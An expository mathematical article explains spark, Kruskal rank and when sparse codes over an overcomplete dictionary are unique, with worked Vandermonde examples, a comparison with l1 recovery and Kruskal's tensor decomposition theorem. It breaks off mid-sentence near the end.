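# Spark, Kruskal rank and when the sparsest solution of an underdetermined linear system is unique

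## The problem and the two numbers that describe a dictionary

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, equals the zero vector. The Kruskal rank is the largest number $r$ such that every set of $r$ columns is linearly independent. For a matrix with more columns than rows, the spark is always one more than the Kruskal rank. The two have separate names mostly because they arose in separate fields. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, introduced the word "spark", which kammerer (2013), in *spark of a matrix*, explains as a fusion of "sparse" and "rank". The Kruskal rank is older and comes from work on tensor decomposition. Both numbers help determine whether a vector written as a combination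 of a few columns can also be written as a different combination of equally few.

### Why one vector has infinitely many codes

Take $n$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space and write them as the columns $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of a $d \times n$ matrix $A$, the dictionary. A code for a vector $y$ is a list of coefficients $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with

$$y = Ax = x_1 a_1 + x_2 a_2 + \dots + x_n a_n.$$

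When $n$ exceeds $d$, the columns cannot all be independent, so there is a nonzero vector $h$ with $Ah = 0$. Such an $h$ is a null vector: a recipe for combining columns so that they cancel. If $x$ is a code for $y$, then $A(x + ch) = Ax + cAh = y$ for every real number $c$, so a single code already brings a whole line of others with it. In general the codes for $y$ fill a flat set of dimension $n - \mathrm{rank}(A)$, which is at least $n - d$. With 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, that leaves at least 9,000 dimensions of freedom. (A vector outside the span of the columns has no code at all, but if $A$ has rank $d$ there are no such vectors.)

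Singling out one code requires a further criterion. A familiar choice is the code with the smallest sum of squares. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that this code is always unique, because the sum of squares is strictly convex, and that it equals $A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} y$ when the dictionary has rank $d$. But it usually uses nearly all the columns, so it doesn't help someone who believes that only a few were involved.

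We can instead count nonzeros. The support of a code is the set of positions at which it is nonzero, and a code is $k$-sparse if its support has at most $k$ positions. A sparsest code for $y$ is one with the smallest support. Some code always attains the minimum, since the count is a whole number, but several codes might tie. The convexity argument doesn't rule out ties here, because the count of nonzeros is not convex, or even continuous.

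### Activations as sums of a few feature directions

The same question comes up with neural networks. A layer with $d$ neurons turns each input into a vector of $d$ numbers, called the activation vector. Researchers interpreting these vectors often assume that the network stores each feature, meaning some property of the input, as one direction in the activation space. They also suspect that networks store more features than the space has dimensions, which they call superposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the features active on an input as a sparse vector $x$, which the network stores as $y = Ax$ in far fewer dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) say a little more cautiously, in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, that every activation vector that occurs is close to a nonnegative combination of at most $k$ of the $n$ feature directions, where $k \ll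 d \ll n$. An observer sees only $y$, so if two different sparse vectors $x$ give the same $y$, the observer can't determine from it which features were active.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a toy example in which a network stores colour in two dimensions. Red is $(1, 0)$, green is $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue is $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, three directions spaced evenly around the circle. A dark red with code $(1/3, 0, 0)$ and a medium salmon with code $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$ both map to the point $(1/3, 0)$, since the salmon's green and blue parts cancel vertically and take $2/3$ off the red horizontally. The two codes differ by a multiple of $(1, 1, 1)$, which is a null vector because equal amounts of the three colours add up to zero. If we allow only nonnegative codes with at most two colours, each point of the plane has exactly one code, and the salmon is excluded because it needs all three.

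That example depends on the sign condition. If negative coefficients are allowed, $(0, -1/3, -1/3)$ is another code for the same point that also uses only two colours. The spark does not depend on the signs of the coefficients, so a criterion based on it counts codes with negative entries as alternatives.

A uniqueness result also can't establish whether a network uses the columns of a given dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) observes that researchers fit wider dictionaries to activations because conventional principal-component, factor and independent-component analyses return at most $d$ directions, but that the extra columns are only candidates. A code is unique only relative to a dictionary, meaning that no other equally short combination of that dictionary's columns gives $y$.

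### From some independent set to every one

The ordinary rank is the size of the largest independent set of columns. The Kruskal rank is the largest k for which every set of k columns is independent, so a single small dependent set makes it low even when the ordinary rank is high.

Let $A$ have the columns $a_1 = (1,0,0)$, $a_2 = (0,1,0)$, $a_3 = (0,0,1)$ and $a_4 = (1,1,0)$. The first three are independent, so the rank is 3. Every pair of columns is independent, since no two are parallel, but the set $\{a_1, a_2, a_4\}$ is dependent because $a_1 + a_2 - a_4 = 0$. The Kruskal rank is therefore 2 and the spark is 3. Because of this dependence, the vector $(2, 1, 0)$ has three sparsest codes, $(2, 1, 0, 0)$, $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ and $(0, -1, 0, 2)$. Each has two nonzeros, and no code for the vector has only one.

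Replacing the last column by $(1, 1, 1)$ leaves the rank at 3 but makes every three columns independent, so the Kruskal rank rises to 3 and the spark to 4. The only null vectors are now multiples of $(1, 1, 1, -1)$. Adding any nonzero multiple to $(2, 1, 0, 0)$ gives a code with at least three nonzeros, so the tie is gone even though the rank is the same. Other vectors still have ties: $(1, 1, 0)$ has the codes $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, -1, 1)$. The theorem that rules out ties for all $k$-sparse codes requires a spark above $2k$, so a spark of 4 is not enough for $k = 2$.

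A dependent set can contain columns that play no part in the dependency. In the first of these two dictionaries, all four columns together are dependent, but $a_3$ is not involved. A circuit is a dependent set that becomes independent when any one column is removed. The only circuit in that dictionary is $\{a_1, a_2, a_4\}$. Every dependent set contains a circuit, because we can keep removing columns until removing any one more would leave an independent set. A circuit has only one null vector, up to scale. If it had two that were not multiples of each other, some combination of them would be zero at one position of the circuit without being zero everywhere. The columns at the remaining positions would then be dependent, which contradicts the definition.

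It follows that the spark is also the size of the smallest circuit and the fewest nonzeros in any null vector. For the second description, a null vector with $m$ nonzeros makes the $m$ columns in its support dependent, so $m$ is at least the spark. Conversely, padding the coefficients of a smallest dependent set with zeros at all other positions gives a null vector. Its number of nonzeros equals the spark, because if it had fewer, its support would be a smaller dependent set. *Sparse Recovery over Graph Incidence Matrices* (2018) uses the second description as the formal definition. It is usually the more useful one, since the difference of two codes for the same vector is a null vector.

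### Why the spark is the Kruskal rank plus one

*Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues, 2016) states the relation alongside its definition of the Kruskal rank. To prove it, suppose the columns of $A$ are dependent and let $s$ be the spark of $A$.

- No set of $s - 1$ columns is dependent, because $s$ is the size of the smallest dependent set. So every set of $s - 1$ columns is independent, and the Kruskal rank is at least $s - 1$.
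- Some set of $s$ columns is dependent. For any $r$ from $s$ up to $n$, one can enlarge that set to $r$ columns, and it stays dependent. So no such $r$ qualifies, and the Kruskal rank is at most $s - 1$.

The Kruskal rank can't exceed the rank, since if every set of $r$ columns is independent then at least one is. Hence

$$\mathrm{spark}(A) = \text{Kruskal rank}(A) + 1 \le \mathrm{rank}(A) + 1 \le d + 1.$$

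A dictionary with $n > d$ that reaches the top value, $d + 1$, has full spark.

Two operations leave all of this unchanged. Multiplying a column by a nonzero number rescales one entry of each null vector without changing which entries are nonzero. Changing the basis of the $d$-dimensional space, which replaces $A$ by $MA$ for an invertible matrix $M$, does not alter the null vectors. So the spark depends only on which sets of feature directions are linearly dependent, not on their lengths or the angles between them.

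### Zero columns, parallel columns and independent columns

A dictionary with a zero column has spark 1 and Kruskal rank 0, the lowest possible values, because a zero column is linearly dependent by itself. A sparsest code never uses a zero column, so one can delete it and work with the spark of the remaining columns.

If no column is zero but two are parallel, the spark is 2 and the Kruskal rank is 1. This case is more serious. When $a_2 = 3a_1$, three units of the first column give the same vector as one unit of the second, so even a code with a single nonzero is ambiguous. Columns that point in opposite directions also count as parallel. *Math for AI safety* illustrates superposition with five features in the plane whose directions form a regular pentagon. No two are parallel, so the spark is 3, the largest value possible in a plane. Six features in a regular hexagon would form three opposite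 pairs, so the spark would fall to 2.

When all the columns are independent, which requires $n \le d$, there is no dependent set, so the definition gives no value for the spark. Sources differ on what value to assign. kammerer sets it to infinity, and so does *An Improved Lower Bound of The Spark With Application* (2012). Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, gives the range of the spark as 2 to $\min(d, n) + 1$, which implies a finite value here and also excludes dictionaries with a zero column. Others use $d + 1$. A value of $n + 1$ would keep the spark one more than the Kruskal rank, which is $n$ in this case. Infinity seems the better choice for studying codes, because with independent columns every code is unique however many nonzeros it has, and a finite spark would make a criterion based on it look stricter than necessary. The choice doesn't affect dictionaries with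 more columns than dimensions, whose spark is always finite.

### A dictionary of six columns in four dimensions

For a worked case it helps to have a dictionary small enough to check by hand but with some room between the number of columns and the number of dimensions. Take $d = 4$, $n = 6$, and let the columns be $(1, t, t^2, t^3)$ for $t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 & 9 & 16 & 25 \\ 0 & 1 & 8 & 27 & 64 & 125 \end{pmatrix}$$

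Thus $a_1$ belongs to $t = 0$ and $a_6$ to $t = 5$. There are fifteen ways to choose four of the six columns, and a single determinant, named after Vandermonde, deals with all of them. For the columns that belong to $t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4$ it is

$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ t_1 & t_2 & t_3 & t_4 \\ t_1^2 & t_2^2 & t_3^2 & t_4^2 \\ t_1^3 & t_2^3 & t_3^3 & t_4^3 \end{pmatrix} = \prod_{i<j} (t_j - t_i).$$

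To prove this, we fix distinct $t_1, t_2, t_3$ and expand the determinant along its last column, which gives a polynomial in $t_4$ of degree at most three. It vanishes when $t_4$ equals $t_1$, $t_2$ or $t_3$, because then two columns coincide. So it must be $C(t_4 - t_1)(t_4 - t_2)(t_4 - t_3)$, where $C$ is the coefficient of $t_4^3$. By the expansion, $C$ is the corresponding three-by-three determinant for $t_1, t_2, t_3$. The same argument reduces that determinant to the two-by-two case, which is $t_2 - t_1$. Multiplying the factors gives the product.

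The six values of $t$ in the dictionary are all different, so no factor is zero. For $t = 0, 1, 2, 3$ the product is $1 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 = 12$, and over the fifteen choices it ranges from 12 to 240. Any four columns are therefore independent, and so are any two or three, since a subset of an independent set is independent. Five vectors in four dimensions are always dependent, so the Kruskal rank is 4 and the spark is 5, which means the dictionary has full spark. The argument does not depend on having six columns, so adding columns for any number of new values of $t$ would leave the spark at 5. This matters when one asks how many features a space can hold.

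The null vectors can be written down too. The rank is 4, so they form a space of dimension $6 - 4 = 2$, and

$$(1, -4, 6, -4, 1, 0) \quad \text{and} \quad (0, 1, -4, 6, -4, 1)$$

span it. (The entries are binomial coefficients with alternating signs, and the cancellation is the old fact that fourth differences of a cubic are zero.) Each has exactly five nonzeros, the minimum that a spark of 5 permits. Since any four columns are independent and any five dependent, every set of five columns is a circuit. There are six of them, one for each column left out.

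## Proving that a sparse code is unique

Suppose that $x$ is a code for $y$ with fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(A)/2$ nonzeros. By the uniqueness theorem, every other code for $y$ has more than $\mathrm{spark}(A)/2$ nonzeros, so $x$ is the unique sparsest code. The proof uses only the fact that $\mathrm{spark}(A)$ is the smallest number of nonzeros in any nonzero null vector of $A$.

### The proof, line by line

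Write $\|x\|_0$ for the number of nonzeros in $x$, and let $z$ be any other code for the same $y$.

1. Since $Ax$ and $Az$ both equal $y$, we have $A(x - z) = 0$. The codes are different, so $x - z$ is not zero and is therefore a null vector.
2. An entry of $x - z$ can be nonzero only where $x$ or $z$ is nonzero. So $x - z$ has at most $\|x\|_0 + \|z\|_0$ nonzeros.
3. Every null vector has at least $\mathrm{spark}(A)$ nonzeros, and so does $x - z$.

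Together these give

$$\|x\|_0 + \|z\|_0 \;\ge\; \|x - z\|_0 \;\ge\; \mathrm{spark}(A).$$

If $\|x\|_0$ is below half the spark, $\|z\|_0$ has to be above half for the sum to reach it. Bruckstein and colleagues give the same proof. Step 2 is a triangle inequality, and *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) points out that it holds although the count of nonzeros is not a true norm. (Doubling a vector doubles any norm but leaves the count alone.)

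The inequality implies slightly more than the theorem. If $z$ is another code for the same vector, the nonzeros of $x - z$ all lie in the union of the two supports, so that union has at least $\mathrm{spark}(A)$ positions. Only $\|x\|_0$ of them are in the support of $x$, so $z$ must use at least $\mathrm{spark}(A) - \|x\|_0$ columns that $x$ does not. For example, if a code over a full-spark dictionary in 1,000 dimensions has 20 nonzeros, swapping two or three features for others can't produce another code for the same vector, because any other code uses at least 981 new columns.

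The dictionary of six columns in four dimensions, whose spark is 5, shows that this count can't be improved. The vector $a_1$ has a code with one nonzero, so any other code for it must use at least four other columns. Four are enough, since $a_1 = 4a_2 - 6a_3 + 4a_4 - a_5$.

### Splitting a null vector to prove the converse

If $2k$ is less than the spark, the theorem guarantees that no two $k$-sparse codes represent the same vector. Otherwise, some vector has at least two different $k$-sparse codes.

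To construct such a pair, take a null vector $h$ with exactly $\mathrm{spark}(A)$ nonzeros. There are at most $2k$ of them, so we can divide the support of $h$ into two parts of at most $k$ positions each. Let $u$ agree with $h$ on one part and be zero elsewhere. Let $v$ agree with $-h$ on the other part and be zero elsewhere. Then $h = u - v$, and $Ah = 0$ becomes

$$Au = Av.$$

Both $u$ and $v$ are $k$-sparse, and they differ because $u - v = h$ is not zero. Kutyniok (2012), in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*, proves both directions together in a few lines, using the same split.

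For the null vector $(1, -4, 6, -4, 1, 0)$ of the example dictionary, moving the negative terms across the equation gives

$$a_1 + 6a_3 + a_5 = 4a_2 + 4a_4,$$

and both sides come to $(8, 16, 40, 112)$. So the 3-sparse code $(1, 0, 6, 0, 1, 0)$ shares its vector with the 2-sparse code $(0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 0)$. The theorem still applies to the code with two nonzeros, which is the only sparsest code of this vector. The code with three nonzeros isn't a sparsest code at all.

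One might ask whether three nonzeros can also produce a real tie, in which two codes are equally short and nothing shorter exists. Adding $a_1$ to both sides does it:

$$2a_1 + 6a_3 + a_5 = a_1 + 4a_2 + 4a_4 = (9, 16, 40, 112).$$

A code for this vector with one or two nonzeros would have to use at least $5 - 3 = 2$ columns that are not on the left side, and at least two that are not on the right. It would then consist of exactly two columns that appear on neither side, but $a_6$ is the only such column. So three nonzeros is the minimum, and at least two codes attain it. The same construction works whenever the spark is odd and at least 3, with a suitable coefficient on the shared column. When the spark is even, splitting the null vector into equal halves gives a tie. Kutyniok's version of the theorem concerns only codes that are already sparsest, so a tie is a counterexample to it, but a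 3-sparse code for a vector that also has a 2-sparse code is not.

Lai, Li and Mondo (2016), in *Spark-Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization*, give a larger example. In a $64 \times 128$ matrix any 65 columns are dependent, so there is a null vector supported on some 65 positions. They split those positions into 50 and 15, which produces a 50-sparse code and a 15-sparse code for the same vector. Knowing only that the code has at most 50 nonzeros is not enough to tell which of the two it was. Splitting the positions into 33 and 32 instead shows that uniform uniqueness already fails at $k = 33$. Splitting them into 64 and 1 gives a code with 64 nonzeros for a multiple of a single column, provided that all 65 coefficients of the null vector are nonzero. If the matrix has full spark, these coefficients are always nonzero, and every code with at most 32 nonzeros is unique.

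The converse concerns the worst $k$-sparse code, and many others may still be unique when $2k$ reaches the spark.

### Equivalent conditions

Together, the two directions show that uniform uniqueness holds, meaning that no two different $k$-sparse codes give the same vector, exactly when $\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$. This is equivalent to every $k$-sparse code being the only sparsest code of its vector. If two different $k$-sparse codes give the same vector, the one with more nonzeros (or either, in a tie) is not the only sparsest code. Conversely, if a $k$-sparse code is not the only sparsest code of its vector, then another code with no more nonzeros gives the same vector, and that code is also $k$-sparse.

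Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore (2006), in *Compressed sensing and best k-term approximation*, list four equivalent conditions in a lemma that they call trivial. In the present notation they are:

- Some function, which they call a decoder, takes $Ax$ back to $x$ for every $k$-sparse $x$.
- No null vector has $2k$ or fewer nonzeros.
- Every set of $2k$ columns has rank $2k$.
- For every set $T$ of $2k$ columns, the matrix $A_T^\top A_T$ is invertible, where $A_T$ contains just those columns.

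The condition $\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$ means that no nonzero null vector of $A$ has $2k$ or fewer nonzeros. Two different $k$-sparse codes for the same vector would differ by such a null vector, so each vector has at most one $k$-sparse code. A decoder that returns any code with the smallest support therefore recovers every $k$-sparse code. Conversely, suppose some decoder recovers every $k$-sparse code. If a nonzero null vector had at most $2k$ nonzeros, we could write it as the difference of two $k$-sparse codes for the same vector, and the decoder would have to return both. So no such null vector exists.

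The condition on ranks is equivalent to the Kruskal rank being at least $2k$. The matrix $A_T^\top A_T$ is invertible exactly when the columns in $T$ are independent. This is because $w^\top A_T^\top A_T w = \|A_T w\|^2$ for any vector $w$ of $2k$ coefficients, so $A_T^\top A_T w = 0$ exactly when $A_T w = 0$. For $k = 2$ in the example dictionary, $A_T$ is square, so the determinant of $A_T^\top A_T$ is the square of the determinant of $A_T$. The fifteen values range from $12^2 = 144$ to $240^2 = 57{,}600$, so all fifteen matrices are invertible.

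Cohen and colleagues assume that $2k \le d$. When $n > d$, the spark is at most $d + 1$, so any matrix with spark above $2k$ already satisfies this assumption.

Some authors state the condition as "$k$ is less than half the spark" and others as "$2k$ is at most the Kruskal rank". These are equivalent because the spark is a whole number and is one more than the Kruskal rank, but it's easy to be off by one when converting.

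| Spark | Kruskal rank | $k$ below spark/2 | $2k$ at most the Kruskal rank | Largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, $2m$ | $2m - 1$ | $k < m$ | $2k \le 2m - 1$ | $m - 1$ |
| odd, $2m + 1$ | $2m$ | $k < m + \tfrac12$ | $2k \le 2m$ | $m$ |
| 3 | 2 | $k < 1.5$ | $2k \le 2$ | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | $k < 2$ | $2k \le 3$ | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | $k < 2.5$ | $2k \le 4$ | 2 |
| 65 | 64 | $k < 32.5$ | $2k \le 64$ | 32 |

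For uniform uniqueness, $k$ must be strictly less than half the spark. The usual mistake is to allow equality. If the spark is 4, some null vector has four nonzeros, and it can be written as the difference of two 2-sparse vectors. Both solve the same system, so uniqueness fails at $k = 2$. Raising the spark from an odd number to the next even one therefore doesn't increase the largest allowed $k$. In the four-column dictionary, changing the last column from $(1,1,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$ raised the spark from 3 to 4 but left the largest $k$ at 1.

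### Certifying a code already in hand

With the example dictionary, the code $(0, -4, 6, 0, 0, 0)$ represents $y = (2, 8, 20, 44)$, because $-4a_2 + 6a_3 = y$. It has two nonzeros, fewer than half the dictionary's spark of 5, so it is the unique sparsest code for $y$. We don't need to check any other combination of columns.

Bruckstein and colleagues find this result surprising, given how short its proof is. In most combinatorial problems, they write, one can hope to check only that no simple modification improves a proposed solution. Here, counting the code's nonzero entries and comparing that number with the spark can prove that no other solution is as sparse. The proof holds however the code was found, even if it came from a guess or an algorithm without any guarantee.

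A lower bound $L$ on the spark can be enough to prove that a code is unique, because a code with fewer than $L/2$ nonzeros also has fewer than half the spark. An upper bound can show that uniform uniqueness fails at some $k$, but it can't determine whether a particular code is unique.

For the same reason, a code that misses the bound may still be unique. *Sparse Recovery over Graph Incidence Matrices* words its lemma as a claim about one code, stating that an $s$-sparse signal is the unique sparsest solution if and only if the spark exceeds $2s$. Only the "if" direction holds for a single code. In the four-column dictionary with last column $(1,1,1)$, the code $(2, 1, 0, 0)$ is the only sparsest code of its vector, although the spark and $2s$ are both 4. The lemma is true if it is stated for all $s$-sparse signals together.

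### Finding the code is a separate problem

A certificate is useful only to someone who already has a code. The decoder of Cohen and colleagues is defined to return a code with the smallest support, but the definition gives no method for computing one. The direct method is to go through the possible supports in order of size and solve for the coefficients on each. For $y = (2, 8, 20, 44)$, this means trying six single columns and then up to fifteen pairs. On the pair $\{a_2, a_3\}$, the top two rows are $x_2 + x_3 = 2$ and $x_2 + 2x_3 = 8$, which give $x_3 = 6$ and $x_2 = -4$. These values also satisfy the other two rows, so by the theorem the search can stop there.

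A dictionary with 10,000 columns has about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ possible supports of size ten. Bruckstein and colleagues note that exhaustive search takes time exponential in the number of columns and that finding a sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so no method is likely to be fast on every dictionary and vector.

The usual substitute is ℓ1 minimisation, also called basis pursuit. It finds the code with the smallest sum of absolute values, $|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|$, rather than the one with the fewest nonzeros. This is a convex problem that linear programming can solve, and its solution is often sparse. But a spark above $2k$ does not guarantee that the ℓ1 solution is the sparsest code, even when that code is $k$-sparse and unique.

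The vector $y = (2, 8, 20, 44)$ is a counterexample. The absolute values in its sparsest code, $(0, -4, 6, 0, 0, 0)$, add up to 10. Another code for it is

$$\left(-\tfrac{16}{15},\; 0,\; \tfrac{2}{3},\; \tfrac{8}{3},\; 0,\; -\tfrac{4}{15}\right),$$

which has four nonzeros and a sum of only $14/3$. No code has a smaller sum. To see this, consider the polynomial $p(t) = -1 + \tfrac53 t - \tfrac13 t^2$. Its values at $t = 0, \dots, 5$ are $-1, \tfrac13, 1, 1, \tfrac13, -1$. For any code $x$ of $y$, the sum of each coefficient times the value of $p$ for its column depends only on $y$: it is $-1 \cdot 2 + \tfrac53 \cdot 8 - \tfrac13 \cdot 20 = \tfrac{14}{3}$. Since none of the values exceeds 1 in size, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to at least $14/3$. Equality requires the coefficients of $a_2$ and $a_5$ to be zero, because $p$ is only $\tfrac13$ there. The remaining four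 columns are independent, so the code is determined. ℓ1 minimisation therefore returns the code with four nonzeros and misses the one with two.

The exact requirement for ℓ1 minimisation is the null space property. It holds at $k$ if, for every null vector $h$ and every set $S$ of at most $k$ positions,

$$\sum_{i \in S} |h_i| < \sum_{i \notin S} |h_i|.$$

Kutyniok compares the two criteria. Every $k$-sparse code is the unique sparsest solution when $k$ is below half the spark, and ℓ1 minimisation recovers all such codes when the null space property holds at $k$. The spark depends on how many entries of a null vector are nonzero, whereas the null space property also depends on their sizes. In $(1, -4, 6, -4, 1, 0)$, the absolute values add up to 16, and two entries, $-4$ and $6$, account for 10, which is more than half. The property therefore fails at $k = 2$, and the positions of those two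 entries are the support of the code that ℓ1 minimisation failed to recover. Rescaling the columns can change whether the null space property holds, but it doesn't change the spark. In this dictionary, the property still fails when all columns are scaled to length 1, because the two largest entries of the corresponding null vector make up about 74 per cent of the total absolute value.

The null space property implies uniform uniqueness, as Lai and colleagues point out. If a nonzero null vector had at most $2k$ nonzero entries, its $k$ largest entries in magnitude would account for at least half of its ℓ1 norm, and the property would fail. The example shows that the converse is false, so the ℓ1 condition is strictly stronger than the spark condition.

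Lai and colleagues misstate the criterion in their Lemma 1.1. As printed, the lemma states that every $s$-sparse vector is the unique solution of their equation (1.2), the ℓ1 problem, if and only if every $2s$ columns are linearly independent. The example dictionary is a counterexample, since any four of its columns are independent but ℓ1 minimisation fails on a 2-sparse code. The lemma is correct for equation (1.1), which minimises the number of nonzeros. The error looks like a slip in numbering, because their captions also label basis pursuit as (1.1) and their Theorem 3.2 states the ℓ1 condition correctly.

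### From Gorodnitsky and Rao to Donoho and Elad

Gorodnitsky and Rao (1997) used the idea before it had its present name. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* credits them with the Uniqueness Representation Property, which a dictionary has if every $d$ of its columns are independent. For $n > d$ this is the same as full spark. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) describes their result as a special case of the uniqueness theorem, stating that when the property holds, a code with at most $d/2$ nonzeros is the unique sparsest one. For the example dictionary this gives $k = 2$, the same bound as the general theorem. But a single dependent set of $d$ columns breaks the property, and the special case then gives no bound. The four-column dictionary that contains $(1,1,0)$ has such a set, though the general theorem still covers its codes with one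 nonzero.

Donoho and Huo began with a particular type of dictionary, two orthonormal bases placed side by side. Kutyniok describes one of their cases, in which the task was to separate a few spikes from a few sinusoids in a signal. According to *The Sparsity Gap* (2010), Donoho and Huo proved a uniqueness result for such pairs of bases, and Gribonval and Nielsen then extended it to every dictionary. The result uses the coherence of the dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine between two different columns.

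Donoho and Elad (2003) replaced these separate conditions with one by proving the uniqueness theorem for any dictionary, with a bound that depends on the spark. When the dictionary has full spark, the theorem reduces to the case of Gorodnitsky and Rao. *The Sparsity Gap* notes that the coherence result for general dictionaries also follows. Donoho and Elad also give a guarantee for ℓ1 minimisation, but it depends on the coherence because the spark alone would not be enough.

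## Using the same condition in tensor decomposition, coding theory and matroid theory

In 1977, Joseph Kruskal needed a condition on every set of $r$ columns for a problem in which the columns are unknown. Chemists, for example, measure mixtures of several substances and want to recover each substance's spectrum and its concentration in each mixture. With two or more substances, the answer is never unique if the measurements form a matrix, but it is often unique if they form a three-way array.

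### Kruskal's theorem for three-way arrays

A matrix $X$ of rank $R$ is a sum of $R$ products $a_r b_r^\top$, or $X = AB^\top$, where $a_r$ and $b_r$ are the columns of $A$ and $B$. (In this part, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are unknown factors, and $k_A$ is the Kruskal rank of $A$.) Sidiropoulos and Bro (2000) point out in *On the uniqueness of multilinear decomposition of N-way arrays* that $(AT)(T^{-1}B^\top)$ equals $X$ for every invertible $T$, so infinitely many pairs of factors fit.

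A three-way array has entries with three indices, and a sum of $R$ rank-one terms has the form

$$x_{ijl} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{lr}.$$

Fixing the third index at $l$ gives a slice, which is the matrix $X_l = A D_l B^\top$, where $D_l$ is diagonal and contains row $l$ of $C$. The slices share $A$ and $B$, so a change of factors has to work for all of them at once. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $D_2$ are square and invertible. Then

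$$X_1 X_2^{-1} = A\, D_1 D_2^{-1} A^{-1},$$

so the columns of $A$ are eigenvectors of a matrix that we can compute from the data. The eigenvalues are the ratios $c_{1r}/c_{2r}$. If these are all different, the eigenvectors are determined up to scale, and $B$ and $C$ follow. This argument, usually attributed to Jennrich, covers the case where $A$ and $B$ have Kruskal rank $R$ and $C$ has Kruskal rank at least 2.

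Kruskal's theorem covers many more cases. If

$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 2,$$

then no shorter sum gives the array, and the $R$ terms are unique. The factors are unique except that one can reorder the terms and move scale between the three vectors within a term. Jennrich's case meets the requirement exactly when $k_C = 2$. Sidiropoulos and Bro note that the Kruskal rank is only implicit in the 1977 paper and that Harshman and Lundy named it later. They also extend the theorem to arrays with $N$ indices, where the Kruskal ranks must add up to at least $2R + N - 1$. For a matrix that would be $2R + 1$, which two factors with $R$ columns can never reach.

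### Why the rank of the factors is not enough

Suppose two columns of $C$ are equal, say $c_1 = c_2$. The first two terms then amount to the matrix $a_1 b_1^\top + a_2 b_2^\top$ combined with a single vector, and

$$a_1 b_1^\top + a_2 b_2^\top = (a_1 + a_2)\, b_1^\top + a_2\, (b_2 - b_1)^\top.$$

This replaces two terms with two different ones and leaves the others unchanged. *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC* (ten Berge and Sidiropoulos, 2002) uses the same kind of mixing to show that a decomposition is not unique if any factor has proportional columns. The rank of $C$ can be as high as $R - 1$ here, so a high rank does not guarantee uniqueness. More generally, if any subset of the terms can be rewritten, so can the whole sum, and a criterion for uniqueness therefore has to rule this out for every subset.

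The proof of Kruskal's theorem also needs a lower bound on the rank of every subset of columns. Landsberg (2009), in *Kruskal's theorem*, and Sidiropoulos and Bro give short versions of the proof. The sum of the slices with weights $v$ is the matrix $A\,\mathrm{diag}(C^\top v)\,B^\top$. If $C^\top v$ has $s$ nonzeros, only $s$ columns of $A$ and the matching $s$ columns of $B$ remain, and the rank of the matrix is at least the sum of the ranks of these two sets of columns, minus $s$. Different weights leave different columns, so the bound must hold for whichever columns are left. The Kruskal rank provides this bound, since any $s$ columns of $A$ have rank at least $\min(s, k_A)$, and any $s$ columns of $B$ have rank at least $\min(s, k_B)$. When $s$ is at most $k_A$ and $k_B$, the matrix therefore has rank $s$.

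Let $A', B', C'$ be another decomposition of the same array into $R$ terms. The same matrix equals $A'\,\mathrm{diag}(C'^\top v)\,B'^\top$, so $C'^\top v$ must have at least $s$ nonzeros. By Kruskal's permutation lemma, if this comparison holds for all weights that leave few enough nonzeros in $C'^\top v$, then $C'$ has the same columns as $C$ up to order and scale. The inequality on the three Kruskal ranks ensures that $s$ is small enough for all the weights the lemma requires.

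### The example columns as factors

If all three factors consist of the first five columns of the example dictionary, $(1, t, t^2, t^3)$ for $t = 0, \dots, 4$, then each has Kruskal rank 4. The sum $4 + 4 + 4 = 12$ is just enough for $R = 5$, so the $4 \times 4 \times 4$ array they produce determines all five columns up to scale, even though five vectors in four dimensions are linearly dependent.

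With all six columns the Kruskal ranks still add up to 12, but $R = 6$ requires 14, so the theorem doesn't apply, and uniqueness does fail. The entry at position $(i, j, l)$ is the sum of $t^{\,i+j+l-3}$ over the six values of $t$ (with $0^0 = 1$), so the array contains only the power sums of degree 0 to 9. A five-point Gauss quadrature rule reproduces all of these sums, with positive weights at about 0.009, 1.140, 2.5, 3.860 and 4.991. The six-term array is therefore also a sum of five terms, and by Kruskal's theorem this is its only decomposition into five terms.

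### A sufficient condition that is not always necessary

Kruskal's inequality can't be weakened by even one. *Toward a generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2018) credits Derksen with the proof and uses his example, a set of rank-one arrays that forms a circuit. The example columns also give such a circuit. Dropping the last row from the third factor makes the Kruskal ranks 4, 4 and 3, and each rank-one array then contains only the powers $t^0, \dots, t^8$. By the Vandermonde determinant, the arrays for any nine values of $t$ are independent, while those for any ten are dependent. Moving five terms of a ten-term dependency to the other side gives one array with two different five-term decompositions. The Kruskal ranks add up to 11, one less than the 12 that Kruskal's inequality requires. The proof of the converse of the sparse uniqueness theorem used the same kind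 of split.

On the other hand, an array can miss the requirement and still have a unique decomposition. ten Berge and Sidiropoulos prove that the condition is necessary for $R = 2$ and $R = 3$ but not for $R = 4$. A simple instance of their counterexample is

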